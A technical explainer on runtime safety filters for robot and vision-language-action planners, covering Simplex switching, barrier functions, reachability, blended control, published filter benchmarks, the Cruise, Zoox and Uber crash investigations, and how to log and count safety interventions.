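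They also flew the drone for 104 simulated hours, or about 1,500 kilometres. On 109 occasions, a safe controller took over and averted a potential failure. The unverified controllers flew the drone more than 96% of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the decision module had switched correctly, but the computer, which wasn't using a real-time operating system, didn't run the safe controller soon enough. If the 34 crashes are separate from the 109 averted failures, nearly a quarter of the switches came too late. The crashes don't contradict the mathematical proof, which assumed that programs run on schedule.

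### Never moving without a verified stop

The weak point of Simplex is the baseline controller, which engineers must prove safe in advance. They have standard ways to do this for systems with simple linear dynamics. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) write in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that there is no direct method for most other systems.

An alternative is to check a complete plan for reaching safety at every step, so that neither the planner nor the baseline controller has to be trusted. The planner proposes the next command, and the baseline controller, which may itself be a neural network, adds further commands meant to bring the robot to safety. The decision module then simulates the whole sequence. If the sequence is safe to the end, the module stores it and the robot carries out the first command. If it isn't, or if the calculation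 takes too long, the robot continues with the sequence stored at the previous step.

For many robots, the escape plan can be a stop. A robot with the rover's brakes, driving towards a wall at 0.8 metres per second, travels 0.08 metres in each tenth-of-a-second step and needs 0.20 metres to stop, so it may take another step only if it has at least 0.28 metres left. At 0.33 metres the check succeeds and the robot moves on to 0.25 metres, where the check fails. The robot then uses the stop it stored a step earlier and comes to rest 0.05 metres from the wall.

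The proof of safety is by induction. The robot starts at rest with a safe plan, which is to stay there. At each later step, it either adopts a new plan that the decision module has checked or continues one that the module checked earlier. So it always has a safe plan, however badly the planner or the baseline controller behaves. The proof requires a correct decision module, an accurate model of the robot and its surroundings, and a final state that stays safe indefinitely. A robot stopped in front of a wall meets the last requirement, but a person can still walk into a stopped robot, and an aircraft can't stop at all. For aircraft, Mehmood and colleagues use a plan in which every plane flies in its own circle, clear of the others.

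They tested the design on simulated F-16s that all flew towards the centre of a circle. Neural networks designed for pairs of aircraft chose the turns meant to keep them apart. With three aircraft, two came within 175 feet of each other. When the decision module checked the same networks' plans and required at least 1,500 feet of separation, the closest approach was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe, but they kept the planes at least 5,342 feet apart, which forced wide detours. With the module, the planes passed 1,600 feet apart and stayed much closer to their intended straight paths.

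A filter that rejected every new plan would be safe but useless. Mehmood and colleagues therefore also prove that the filter never interferes when three conditions hold: every command from the planner is recoverable, the baseline controller finds a safe continuation whenever one exists, and the decision module accepts every safe plan. Real systems don't fully meet the last two conditions. In one of the paper's simulations, with seven robots crossing a circle, the module rejected a plan because the baseline controller had produced two paths that intersected. An override can therefore come from a weak baseline controller as well as from a bad command, and a count of overrides doesn't distinguish the two.

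### Allowing for everything that might happen

Simulating a single path is enough only if the robot knows exactly where it is and how it will move. Otherwise the filter has to calculate a reachable set, which contains every state the robot could be in at each future moment given the possible errors. The plan passes if the whole set avoids obstacles. For the seven robots, this calculation took about two milliseconds on a laptop, which is fast enough to repeat at every step. The set grows as the plan runs further ahead, and larger errors make it grow more, so the filter rejects more plans that would have been safe.

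Hamilton-Jacobi reachability goes further and calculates the exact boundary between the states from which the robot can still avoid failure and those from which it can't, whatever it does. Let h(s) be the safety margin in state s, negative if the robot has failed. The method then finds

V(s) = min { h(s), the largest V(s′) that any action can reach },

where s′ is the next state. V is the worst margin the robot will have from now on if it acts as safely as possible. Where V is negative, failure is already unavoidable. A filter with the exact V could leave the planner alone until the last moment at which a safe action still exists, so no correct filter could intervene less.

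Classical methods of calculating the safety value need known dynamics, a hand-written description of failure and a system with only a few variables. A kitchen seen through two cameras meets none of these requirements. In *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) instead train a neural network to estimate the safety value, and let the user state in ordinary language what the robot must avoid. If the estimate for the planner's action falls below a small positive threshold, the filter generates alternatives, some with a network trained for safety and others by slightly altering the planner's action. It uses the alternative closest to the planner's action among those that meet the threshold.

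A filter that uses a neural network could handle rules that no distance formula expresses, such as not toppling a stack. In experiments, it reduced violations and had partial success on constraints the network had not seen in training. But the filter no longer has an exact safety boundary, so it cannot guarantee safety. The version that works from images interprets the scene using the internal representations of π0.5, a widely used vision-language-action model. If π0.5 is also the planner, a misread image can cause errors in both the planner and the filter.

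### Control barrier functions

Most filters for vision-language-action models use a control barrier function instead. It doesn't need a second controller or a stored plan, and it usually changes the planner's command only a little.

The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state x that is positive when the robot is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The safe set is all states with h(x) ≥ 0. In the simplest case h is the distance to the nearest obstacle. The filter then requires

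dh/dt ≥ −α h,

where α is a positive constant. The margin may shrink, but the less of it there is, the more slowly it must shrink, and at h = 0 it may not shrink at all. A robot that starts in the safe set and always satisfies this condition never leaves it.

Suppose a robot is driving straight at a wall and α is 2 per second. Here h is the distance to the wall, which falls at the robot's speed, so the filter limits the speed to 2h. At 0.6 metres from the wall the limit is 1.2 metres per second, so a planner command of 1.0 passes unchanged. At 0.2 metres the limit is 0.4, so the filter reduces the same command to 0.4. If the planner keeps commanding 1.0, the filter starts to slow the robot at 0.5 metres, and from there the remaining distance halves about every third of a second but never reaches zero.

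In three dimensions there are usually many safe commands, and the filter picks the one nearest to the planner's. In symbols, it chooses the command u that minimises

‖u − u_planner‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α h.

If the robot is 0.2 metres from the wall and the planner commands 1.0 metres per second towards it and 0.5 along it, the filter cuts the speed towards the wall to 0.4 and leaves the speed along it unchanged. The robot keeps moving along the wall and may still reach its goal, whereas a Simplex switch to a braking controller would have stopped it.

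The constant α decides how early the filter acts. At 10 per second, the filter would not slow the robot approaching at 1.0 metres per second until it was 10 centimetres from the wall. If a planner always slows down smoothly by itself from 0.3 metres, a filter with α = 2 would override it on every approach, while one with α = 10 would probably never override the same planner.

A large α also makes it more dangerous to assume, as the wall calculation does, that the robot can change speed instantly. At one metre from the wall, with α = 2, the permitted speed is 2 metres per second, but a robot with the rover's brakes would need 1.25 metres to stop from that speed. It would obey the filter until its brakes could no longer slow it as quickly as the filter required, and then it would hit the wall. Designers can build braking into h, choose a smaller α, or rely on the motors being strong enough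 to follow every command. The last option usually works for robot arms moving at modest speeds.

A Simplex system can also base its switching rule on a barrier function. *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture for Systems with Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* (2022) did this for a neural network controlling a small simulated power grid. The system switched to the baseline controller only shortly before a violation would have become unavoidable.

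### Switching or blending

A Simplex switch is all or nothing. In June 2026 Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, proposed mixing the planner's action with a safe one instead. Lui Sha is among the authors. The robot carries out

(1 − λ) × planner's action + λ × safe action,

where the weight λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. If the planner asks for 1.0 metres per second and the safe action is to stand still, a weight of 0.1 gives 0.9 and a weight of 0.6 gives 0.4. The robot slows down gradually well before it reaches the boundary, without the jolt of a late switch.

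Cao and colleagues count barrier functions among the all-or-nothing methods, since the filter does nothing until its condition fails. That seems a little harsh, because a barrier filter's correction starts at zero and grows as the robot gets closer to danger, so it needn't cause a jolt. Their main reason for blending, though, is to help a planner that is still learning, because a hard override hides the consequences of the planner's own action.

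Blending two actions can produce one that is worse than either. If the planner wants to pass a post on the left and the safe controller wants to pass it on the right, an even mixture drives the robot into the post. The paper's formula for λ is designed to keep the probability of an unsafe action below a chosen tolerance, using an approximation of how safety varies between the two actions. The design can also keep a hard override for cases where a check on the action itself fails. Blending also makes interventions hard to count, because if λ is rarely exactly zero, the robot is almost always doing something slightly different from what the planner commanded.

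### What AEGIS guarantees, and what happened

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, December 2025) describes AEGIS, a system that puts a barrier function behind a vision-language-action model. At the start of a task, a separate vision-language model uses the scene and the instruction to identify the one object the robot is most likely to hit, such as a red milk carton. A detector finds that object in the image, and depth cameras turn it into a cloud of points in space. AEGIS fits the smallest ellipsoid around the points, puts another around the gripper, and uses the distance between the two as h. The planner's commands then go through the optimisation above, which takes about a third of a millisecond.

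The theorem guarantees that the gripper will not collide with the obstacle if the system has identified the obstacle correctly and the ellipsoids completely enclose both the obstacle and the gripper. It doesn't cover the rest of the arm or any other object.

AEGIS was tested with the planner π0.5 on SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks built for the purpose, with everyday objects placed near the target or in the robot's path. Each of the 16 tasks was run 50 times at each of two difficulty levels, for 1,600 runs in all. AEGIS raised the share of collision-free runs from 18.7% to 77.9% when the robot could move its gripper but not rotate it, and from 17.1% to 68.9% when it could do both. The robot also completed more tasks with AEGIS, largely because it was less likely to knock things over and bury the object it was looking for. In the setting without rotation, its completion rate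 rose from 50.9% to 68.1%.

This is a large improvement, but collisions still occurred in more than a fifth of the runs, despite a theorem that guarantees none. Hu and colleagues attribute most of the remaining collisions to perception errors. The vision-language model named the wrong object, the detector misplaced it, or cleaning up the point cloud made it look smaller than it was. AEGIS discards the farthest 20% of the points as likely errors, and if some of them belonged to the carton, the ellipsoid no longer encloses it. Other collisions involved parts of the arm that the filter didn't protect.

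None of this contradicts the theorem, since its conditions didn't hold, but the filter can't detect that. It calculates h from its own ellipsoids, so h can stay well above zero, and a log of h would indicate a safe run, even when the forearm sweeps a glass off the table.

### More of the arm

Two filters from September 2026 protect more of the robot than just the gripper. One of them, from *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026), surrounds the gripper, wrist and forearm with five ellipsoids and applies the barrier condition to each. With the same perception and stationary obstacles, guarding the wrist and forearm as well as the gripper reduced the share of runs with collisions from 31.3% to 25.2%.

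When the filter received the obstacle's exact shape and position from the simulator, collisions fell to 14.4%, so perfect perception would have prevented a good part of the remaining collisions, but less than half. Some of the rest may be harmless, because the benchmark counts a run as a collision if the obstacle moves more than a millimetre for any reason, including a nudge from another object. The filter also did not protect the elbow and upper arm, and it only approximates how the forearm will move when the gripper does.

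The filter in *VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) computes h for the entire scene at once instead of picking out one dangerous object. It divides the workspace into small cells and uses depth sensors to mark which are occupied. It then solves Poisson's equation, a standard equation in physics, to obtain h, a smooth function that is zero on every surface and positive in the free space between. The filter applies the barrier condition at several hundred points spread over the whole arm and whatever the gripper is holding. A fine grid over the whole workspace would take a quarter of a second to update, so the filter uses a coarse grid everywhere and a fine one around the task, which takes under a hundredth of a second.

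On SafeLIBERO, the researchers' filter raised the share of collision-free runs from 23.1% to 91.2%. AEGIS reached 73.0% in the same tests, even though the researchers gave it the identity of the obstacle. Most of the difference came from the points their filter uses to cover the held object, because a gripper can clear a milk carton by two centimetres and still hit it with the bowl it is carrying. Without those points, their filter reached only 76.7%.

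With the stricter filter, the robot finished the task without a collision in 52.1% of runs, compared with 54.4% with AEGIS, a difference within the margin of error. In runs where AEGIS let the robot hit something and then finish, the stricter filter often prevented the collision but left the robot unable to complete the task. Wilkinson and colleagues say that many deployments require this trade-off. Whether it is worthwhile depends on what the robot might hit, such as a cereal box or a person's hand.

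The remaining collisions had causes that a better h wouldn't remove. Some obstacles were never in view, and some objects slipped in the gripper after the filter had recorded their shape. The team also ran the filter on a real Franka arm putting a banana into a bowl. In one continuous trial, a person and a ball repeatedly got in the way, and the arm completed the task twice with h positive throughout. The trial shows that the system runs fast enough with real sensors, but the paper gives no collision rate for the real arm.

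### Obstacles that move

AEGIS locates its obstacle once, at the start. *Your Model Already Knows* tests how much this matters by adding objects that slide across the robot's path in a second and a half. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the unfiltered planner had a collision in 76% of runs. A filter that was given the exact position of one obstacle at the start, and never updated it, only reduced this to 71%. The paper's own filter, which updates positions at every step, reduced it to 27%. With stationary obstacles, the paper's filter did slightly worse than the fixed filter, 27% against 21%, presumably because only the fixed filter was given its obstacle's exact position.

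Agarwal tracks the obstacle with less computation, by following a few points on it from one camera frame to the next. Across six kinds of test, five with a moving obstacle and one without, collisions fell from 65.6% of runs to 27.3%, compared with 35.7% for AEGIS. The share of runs in which the arm touched the obstacle fell from 53.9% to 13.2%. The filter altered about a quarter of all commands. On a small real arm, with someone carrying the obstacle by hand, the arm touched it in 3 of 16 runs with the filter and 11 of 16 without. The arm completed the task in 11 runs with the filter and 13 without.

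The filter tracks whichever object it picked at the start, even if that choice was wrong. In 6 of 624 runs, the vision-language model chose a plausible but incorrect name, so the filter protected the wrong object. Fast obstacles also limit the filter, because its map is always slightly out of date and an obstacle can approach the arm faster than the arm can retreat.

### When no safe command exists

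A fast-moving obstacle, or several obstacles at once, can leave the optimisation with no solution. The filter must then send a command even though every available one would break the barrier condition for some part of the arm.

When the filter finds no safe option, the robot in *Your Model Already Knows* makes an emergency stop. Agarwal's current version instead carries out the planner's original command and records that it did so, which seems the wrong way round because the filter has just failed to find a safe way to act. Agarwal acknowledges this, treats the fall in collisions as an experimental result rather than a guarantee, and suggests adding a safe fallback.

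Stopping is better, but a moving object may still hit an arm that stops in its path. Black-Box Simplex avoids this problem for hazards that its model predicts correctly, because the robot takes a step only if it has a checked escape plan. A designer could combine the two methods, using a barrier function for small corrections and a stored stopping plan when the barrier function finds no solution. The system would have to check the stopping plan at every step against the same imperfect map of the scene.

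## What can go wrong when a safety layer steps in?

Every intervention makes the robot do something, even if only stop, and that action has its own risks. For example, cutting the power to a two-legged robot makes it fall. A correction can also work as intended but leave the robot in a state its planner can't plan from.

### Where the planner has never been

A planner trained by imitation learns what people did in the situations they recorded. Suppose the gripper approaches a cup from the right in every demonstration, and a safety filter moves it 10 centimetres up and to the left to avoid a passing hand. This prevents a collision, but it also causes a distribution shift, because the next camera image shows the cup from an angle that appears in none of the demonstrations. The planner still outputs a motion, but its training gives it little guidance on which one to choose. If that motion is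 slightly wrong, the gripper ends up even further from anything in the demonstrations, and the next motion will probably be worse.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, measured how much damage this can do. Their planners were diffusion policies, which refine random numbers step by step into a short sequence of motions. A simulated arm learned three standard tasks (lifting a cube, moving a can and fitting a square nut onto a peg) from 200 human demonstrations each. The researchers added a ball that moved around the table in set patterns and ran each task 100 times under each kind of control. One filter used a barrier function, which could push the arm aside. Their own filter, PACS (path-consistent safety filtering), only slowed or stopped the arm along the path the planner had chosen.

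| Control | Cube | Can | Square nut | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper control, no filter | 100% | 99% | 74% | 91% |
| Joint control, no filter | 92% | 83% | 34% | 70% |
| Barrier function | 11% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| PACS, stopping before any contact | 97% | 80% | 30% | 69% |
| PACS, allowing only gentle contact | 93% | 85% | 38% | 72% |

The fall from 91% to about 70% comes mostly from a change in how the robot was controlled, not from the safety filters. The unprotected policy controlled the gripper's position directly, but the filters needed commands for each joint, and the conversion probably lost some accuracy. This mattered most for the square nut. The second row shows the effect of the conversion with no filter acting. Compared with that row, braking along the path caused no detectable loss in performance, while the barrier function ruined it.

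Distribution shift may not fully explain that collapse. Römer and colleagues also tested a version of PACS that handled the planner's motions one at a time instead of as a sequence, and it succeeded only 41% to 44% of the time. How a system carries out a planner's output can therefore greatly affect its success rate, and some of the barrier function's losses could have a similar cause.

The experiment on a real Franka arm gives better evidence of distribution shift. The robot had to put red blocks into a box while a person took green ones from the same table. It succeeded in 80% of runs with PACS, 43% with the barrier function and 77% with no filter. A plot of the gripper's positions shows that the barrier function often pushed the arm outside the region the demonstrations covered, and that the planner often failed to bring it back. When the planner did recover, it usually took a few seconds.

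Barrier functions don't always reduce the number of tasks a robot completes. The robot completed more tasks with AEGIS, which also uses a barrier function, but the obstacles in that test stood still. The damage depends on how far and how often the filter pushes the robot, and on how varied the planner's training was.

### Slowing down instead of turning aside

PACS turns each sequence from the planner into a smooth trajectory through the same positions. It runs the same kind of check as Black-Box Simplex a thousand times a second, allowing for every movement the person might make. But its escape plan is always to stop along the planner's path.

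Staying on the path helps because the planner on the real arm received camera images and joint angles, but no speeds. An arm halfway to a block gives the same joint angles whether it is moving or standing still, and nearly the same image. When the person's hand moves away, the planner therefore continues from a situation much like those in its training. Römer and colleagues left out the speeds deliberately. For a planner that used them, a stationary arm in mid-reach might differ as much from the training data as an arm in the wrong place.

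Slowing a robot down while keeping it on its path wouldn't suit a task where timing matters. For example, a robot that slows down halfway through throwing a ball will miss, even though it stays on its path.

The researchers also had the arm take a block from a moving hand and put a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Across all the real tasks, the planners succeeded in 79% of runs without the filter and 80% with it. Every run without the filter broke the safety rule, and the robot was in violation 56% of the time on average. The rule also counts moments when the robot and the person could have met with too much force if the person had moved in the worst possible way, so not every violation was a collision.

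PACS has no way to get the arm around an obstacle that stays in its path. The arm waits for a hand to move away, but if someone leaves a box there, it may wait indefinitely, because the planner can keep proposing much the same path and the filter will keep rejecting it. Römer and colleagues designed PACS for moving obstacles and leave stationary ones to future work. A designer could let the robot brake first and go around only if the path stays blocked. This would still put the robot in positions unfamiliar to the planner, though less often, and training the planner on more varied motions, as in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, might help it handle them.

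### Cruise: the wrong manoeuvre after a crash

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car began braking a quarter of a second before it struck her at about 30 kilometres per hour. It ran over her and stopped less than two seconds later. Within a tenth of a second it started moving again, reached 12 kilometres per hour and dragged her about 6 metres.

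The second movement was a safety measure. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes a collision detection subsystem that chose what the car should do after a crash. Often the car would pull over, because a car standing in traffic can cause another collision. In other cases it would stay where it was. The choice depended on who or what was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed.

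Cruise (2024) later published an analysis by the engineering firm Exponent that explains why the subsystem chose wrongly. Just before the impact, only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent towards the next lane, was in view of the car's laser sensors. The subsystem therefore placed her beside the car and classified a frontal collision as a side collision. The software responded to side collisions with a stop in the outermost lane instead of an emergency stop. The car was already in that lane, but an error in its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and drove on to find another.

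A much simpler check, which compared how far each wheel had turned, ended the manoeuvre. The left rear wheel, where the pedestrian's legs were, had turned by a different amount from the others. The software treated the mismatch as a fault in the car and ordered an immediate stop. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after the impact. Its side camera had shown her legs throughout, but the software never identified them as part of a person.

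Exponent found no hardware failure or software malfunction that could have contributed. The pull-over routine responded as designed to the collision the car had recorded, but that record was wrong. The routine also seems to have lacked a sensible default for a car that has hit someone and has poor information about where they are. Staying put blocks a lane and risks another collision, but moving can kill a person under the car. Exponent concludes that an attentive human driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking.

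Cruise recalled the software in 950 units and said its update would have kept the car stationary in this case.

Restarting has also been a problem for Zoox, another robotaxi company, which Amazon owns. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes rare circumstances in which a vehicle that had stopped or slowed to a crawl could lose track of a person lying right beside it and then drive off. The person who resets an industrial arm after an emergency stop can look first, but a driverless taxi may have nobody on board to look. Zoox says that a separate system detects impacts and alerts its remote staff, but this doesn't cover someone who has fallen down next to the vehicle without being hit.

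### Zoox: braking that nobody needed

Zoox had earlier recalled its software for braking too readily. Zoox describes two crashes in April 2024, both involving test vehicles with safety drivers. In Las Vegas, a vehicle braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist next to it just as a motorcyclist behind was accelerating, apparently to overtake. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcyclist riding between lanes quickly approached another Zoox vehicle from behind and crossed from one side of the vehicle's lane to the other. The software wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit the vehicle from behind. Claims Journal (2025) reports that both motorcyclists were injured.

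The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), examined hard braking that Zoox's software commanded. Its *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that the company's vehicles contributed to four collisions involving vulnerable road users, three of which injured people. The March 2025 recall covered 258 vehicles, all of which had received corrected software by November 2024.

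The brakes did what the software commanded. The recall attributes the error to the automated driving software as a whole and doesn't name a separate safety layer, so this may not have been a case of one program overriding another. The danger to the motorcyclist behind would be the same either way.

Zoox told the regulator that it did not consider either problem a defect, because such situations were rare and the harm was minor. It has a point about rarity, since both crashes also required a motorcyclist in an awkward position, and needless braking on an empty road hurts nobody. But designers have to expect that a robotaxi will often have someone close behind it.

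Cruise had a similar problem. It acknowledged in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-067* that unexpected braking could increase the risk of a rear-end collision with someone following closely. NHTSA had opened its investigation in December 2022. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) lists 1,194 affected units.

### Choosing between two kinds of error

A safety layer usually has to act on uncertain evidence, so its designers must decide how much evidence should trigger a stop. Let p be the probability that a hazard is real, H the cost of failing to stop for a real one and S the cost of stopping for nothing. Carrying on costs pH on average, and stopping costs (1 − p)S, so stopping is better when

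p > S / (S + H).

A needless stop by a robot arm bolted to a bench may waste a few seconds of work. If missing a hazard is 10,000 times worse than that, the arm should stop whenever the probability of a hazard is above about 1 in 10,000. On a busy road, a needless stop could also injure whoever is behind, so hard braking should require stronger evidence of a hazard.

When real hazards are rare, even a good detector will cause mostly needless stops. Suppose a robot passes people 10,000 times and meets a real hazard on 10 of those passes. At a cautious setting, its detector might catch 99% of the hazards and raise a false alarm on 2% of the harmless passes. The robot would then make about 10 necessary stops and 200 needless ones. A less sensitive setting might reduce false alarms to 0.2% of harmless passes, or about 20 needless stops, but miss 10% of the hazards instead of 1%.

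Better sensors can reduce both kinds of error. With the same sensors and software, reducing one kind usually increases the other.

The calculation above treats each stop separately, but repeated stops change how people respond to later ones. When a robot keeps stopping for no visible reason, workers tend to stop looking for the cause and restart it out of habit, even after the occasional justified stop. Someone under pressure to get work done may then switch the safety layer off, or a manager may decide that the robot can run without it. An estimate of the harm from a spurious stop should therefore include some of the harm that occurs later, when the safety layer is off.

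A less sensitive safety layer can make a workplace safer if people would switch off a stricter one. A layer that would prevent 99% of accidents, but that people switch off a tenth of the time, prevents only about 89%. A layer that would prevent 95% and always stays on does better. Designers should check that people really would switch off the stricter layer before using this as an argument for fewer stops.

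### Uber: brakes held back

The most serious documented example comes from a company's design choices. On 18 March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, a test car with Uber's automated driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. The accident report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs what the software did.

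The car's sensors detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it ignored her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was walking into the car's lane. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

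It then held off hard braking for one second, by design. Uber called this "action suppression" and had introduced it because it was concerned that false alarms would trigger extreme manoeuvres. The pause gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but she got no alert when it began. She had been streaming a television programme on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact.

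When the second was over, the software still didn't brake hard. Its designers had limited braking to 7 metres per second squared and allowed hard braking only if it could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise the software was meant to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. The car hit the woman at about 63 kilometres per hour.

The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of what the pause cost. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, the car was travelling at 19.3 metres per second, about 22 metres from her. Even with full permitted braking from that instant, it would have needed

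19.3² / (2 × 7) ≈ 27 metres

to stop. Uber had also limited how quickly the braking force could build up. If the car had started to brake at once within that limit, it would still have hit her at about 56 kilometres per hour. With the faster build-up that Uber adopted after the crash, the figure would have been about 37. The pause mattered, but so did the other restrictions, all of which made the car's emergency braking gentler.

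A separate safety layer might have saved her. The car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system disabled whenever it was driving. The companies' reasons were that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could have interfered with each other, and that the brakes had no way to prioritise one system over the other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the crash with its system switched on. In 17 of them, the car slowed enough for the woman to walk clear, and in the other three it hit her at under 16 kilometres per hour. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and Volvo had an interest in the result. But in closed-course tests by the British organisation Thatcham Research, the standard car also avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed sharply before hitting it.

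The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor. It accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre can be reasonable in a system still under development, where designers expect false alarms. But it objected that Uber had removed protection without adequately replacing it. The remaining protection was the operator, who had little to do for long stretches and had looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving during the trip.

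After the crash, Uber removed the pause in stages, allowed hard braking even when it could only soften an impact, and worked with Volvo to keep both braking systems on. It reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 40 kilometres per hour, down from up to 72, so the result doesn't show that the pause had been unnecessary at the higher speed.

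Uber had reason to worry about sudden braking. Its test cars had been in 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode over the preceding 18 months, and in 25 of them another vehicle had rear-ended the test car. The figures don't show how many of these followed needless braking, but they suggest that stopping suddenly in traffic was a real risk for these cars.

### Early corrections and late ones

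Overrides might be easier to accept if they were less abrupt. *Safety with Agency* (Lidard and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute, tested this on people driving a simulated racing car. The drivers' steering and pedal inputs replaced the planner's commands, and a filter could alter those inputs before they reached the car.

One filter, like the Hamilton-Jacobi filter, took over only at the last moment when it could still prevent a crash or keep the car on the track. The researchers' own filter started earlier and made smaller changes. A neural network trained in the simulator estimated Q(s, a), the safety margin the car could still maintain after taking action a in state s. The best Q available in a state corresponds to V in the Hamilton-Jacobi method. The filter chose the action closest to the driver's that didn't let this margin shrink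 too fast. Suppose the margin is 5 metres and the filter lets it fall by at most a tenth at each step. Any steering or braking that keeps at least 4.5 metres available then passes unchanged, and the filter adjusts anything riskier just enough to meet the limit. This is a barrier function learned from experience, so nobody has to write equations for the car's motion.

In *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, d'Oleire Uquillas reports an experiment that divided 83 drivers into three groups: one with no safety filter, one with last-moment overrides and one with early corrections. Early corrections kept failures close to zero, far fewer than with no filter and no more than with last-moment overrides. Drivers who received early corrections also felt more in control, were more satisfied and had smoother rides than those who were overridden at the last moment.

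People may be more willing to leave such a filter on, but a study in a racing simulator can't show what they would do after months of use. The participants also knew that a crash would hurt nobody, so they may have found briefly losing control to a filter more annoying than reassuring.

The result doesn't carry over easily to learned planners. A planner has no feeling of control to protect, and the barrier function that Römer and colleagues tested severely disrupted the task even though it also made corrections before the last moment. A person nudged a metre off the racing line can see the next corner and steer for it, while a planner trained on 200 demonstrations may have seen no examples of how to continue from its new position. For such a planner, the direction of a correction probably matters more than its size, and slowing down on the planned path is less likely to disrupt the task than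 a gentle push to the side.

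## What counts as one intervention, and how is a rate worked out?

Suppose a mobile robot is heading for the edge of a loading dock, and its safety filter holds its speed below the planner's command for two seconds. If the filter checks commands 50 times a second, this can be counted as 100 altered commands, one continuous intervention, or zero stops. All three counts are correct, so a company can report a large number or a small one for the same event.

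Published studies differ in which of these units they use. Agarwal counted altered commands, Phan and colleagues counted runs in which the baseline controller took over, and Desai and colleagues counted averted failures, so readers can't tell from their figures which planner needed the most help.

The number of altered commands also depends on how often the filter checks. At 1,000 checks a second, the same two seconds at the loading dock would produce 2,000 altered commands. They would still count as one intervention, because an intervention is a whole episode, however many commands it covers.

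With both Black-Box Simplex and gatekeeper, even a count of episodes can depend on the backup controller as well as the planner. Gatekeeper, described in *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026), leaves the planner in control only while the robot can follow it a little longer and still switch safely to a backup. A log therefore needs to include the filter's version and settings.

### Five classes

A count of episodes still treats a slight trim and a sudden loss of power as equals. One workable scheme sorts them into five classes:

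| Class | What happens | Size of the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed command | The filter alters the planner's command, and the robot carries on with its task | Largest and average difference between the two commands |
| Slowed motion | The robot keeps to the planned path but moves along it more slowly | Lowest speed, as a share of the planned speed |
| Protective stop | The safety layer brings the robot to a controlled halt | Speed when braking began, and distance covered before the halt |
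| Hardware trip | An interlock or a motor drive cuts the power at once | Speed and load at that moment, and how far the robot moved or sagged afterwards |
| Human takeover | A person stops the robot or takes the controls | What the person did, and how far it departed from the planned motion |

ISO's term "protective stop" also covers stops that cut the power immediately. The scheme puts those under hardware trips because they are harder on the robot and whatever it is carrying.

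The size of a correction can indicate how bad the planner's command was. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) uses correction size this way for a drone whose filter makes the smallest change that keeps the drone safe. This works less well for a Simplex switch, where the size depends mostly on what the baseline controller does. If that controller brakes to a halt, the correction is large even when the planner's command was only slightly unsafe.

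Each record also needs a duration, a cause, and the time left before harm. The duration runs from the first altered command until the planner has control again. For stops, it helps to record the wait for a restart separately, since a two-second stop can lead to a ten-minute delay if nobody is nearby to reset the robot.

The time left before harm runs from the moment the safety layer steps in to the moment the planner's command would have hurt someone or broken something. For the robot that drives at a wall at one metre per second, a barrier function with α = 2 steps in with half a second left, and one with α = 10 with a tenth of a second left. In both episodes the safety layer trims the command, and they may look equally mild in a log, but a slightly late sensor reading could turn the second into a collision.

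The cause given for an intervention should include which check acted and, once someone has investigated, why. The planner may have chosen badly, a camera may have failed, a message may have arrived late, or a person may have stepped in front of a robot that was behaving well. Limits that exist for reasons other than safety, such as the clip on rotations that reduces noise in training, belong in a separate list.

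An optimiser can return a command that differs from the planner's only in the fifth decimal place, so the log should leave out differences below a stated threshold, perhaps 1% of top speed. Filters that blend two actions need such a threshold even more. If a filter trims a command, then slows the arm and finally stops it, the whole sequence should be logged as one protective stop, with the earlier phases kept in that stop's record.

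Human takeovers need their own total because a person, rather than the safety layer, makes them. They belong in the log because they show what people had to handle when the safety layer didn't. Their total also includes emergency stop presses, except those that only switch the robot off at the end of a shift.

### Chattering

A filter can switch on and off many times a second, so that the command keeps jumping between the planner's version and the filter's. Engineers call this chattering, and *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters* (2023) describes how it happens. The planner pushes the robot towards a limit, and the filter pushes it back. The robot is now slightly further from the limit, so the planner's next command passes unchanged and brings it close again.

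If the filter at the loading dock had switched on and off at alternate checks, it would have altered 50 commands instead of 100, but in 50 separate episodes instead of one. The robot would appear to need half as much correction if we counted altered commands, but 50 times as much if we counted episodes.

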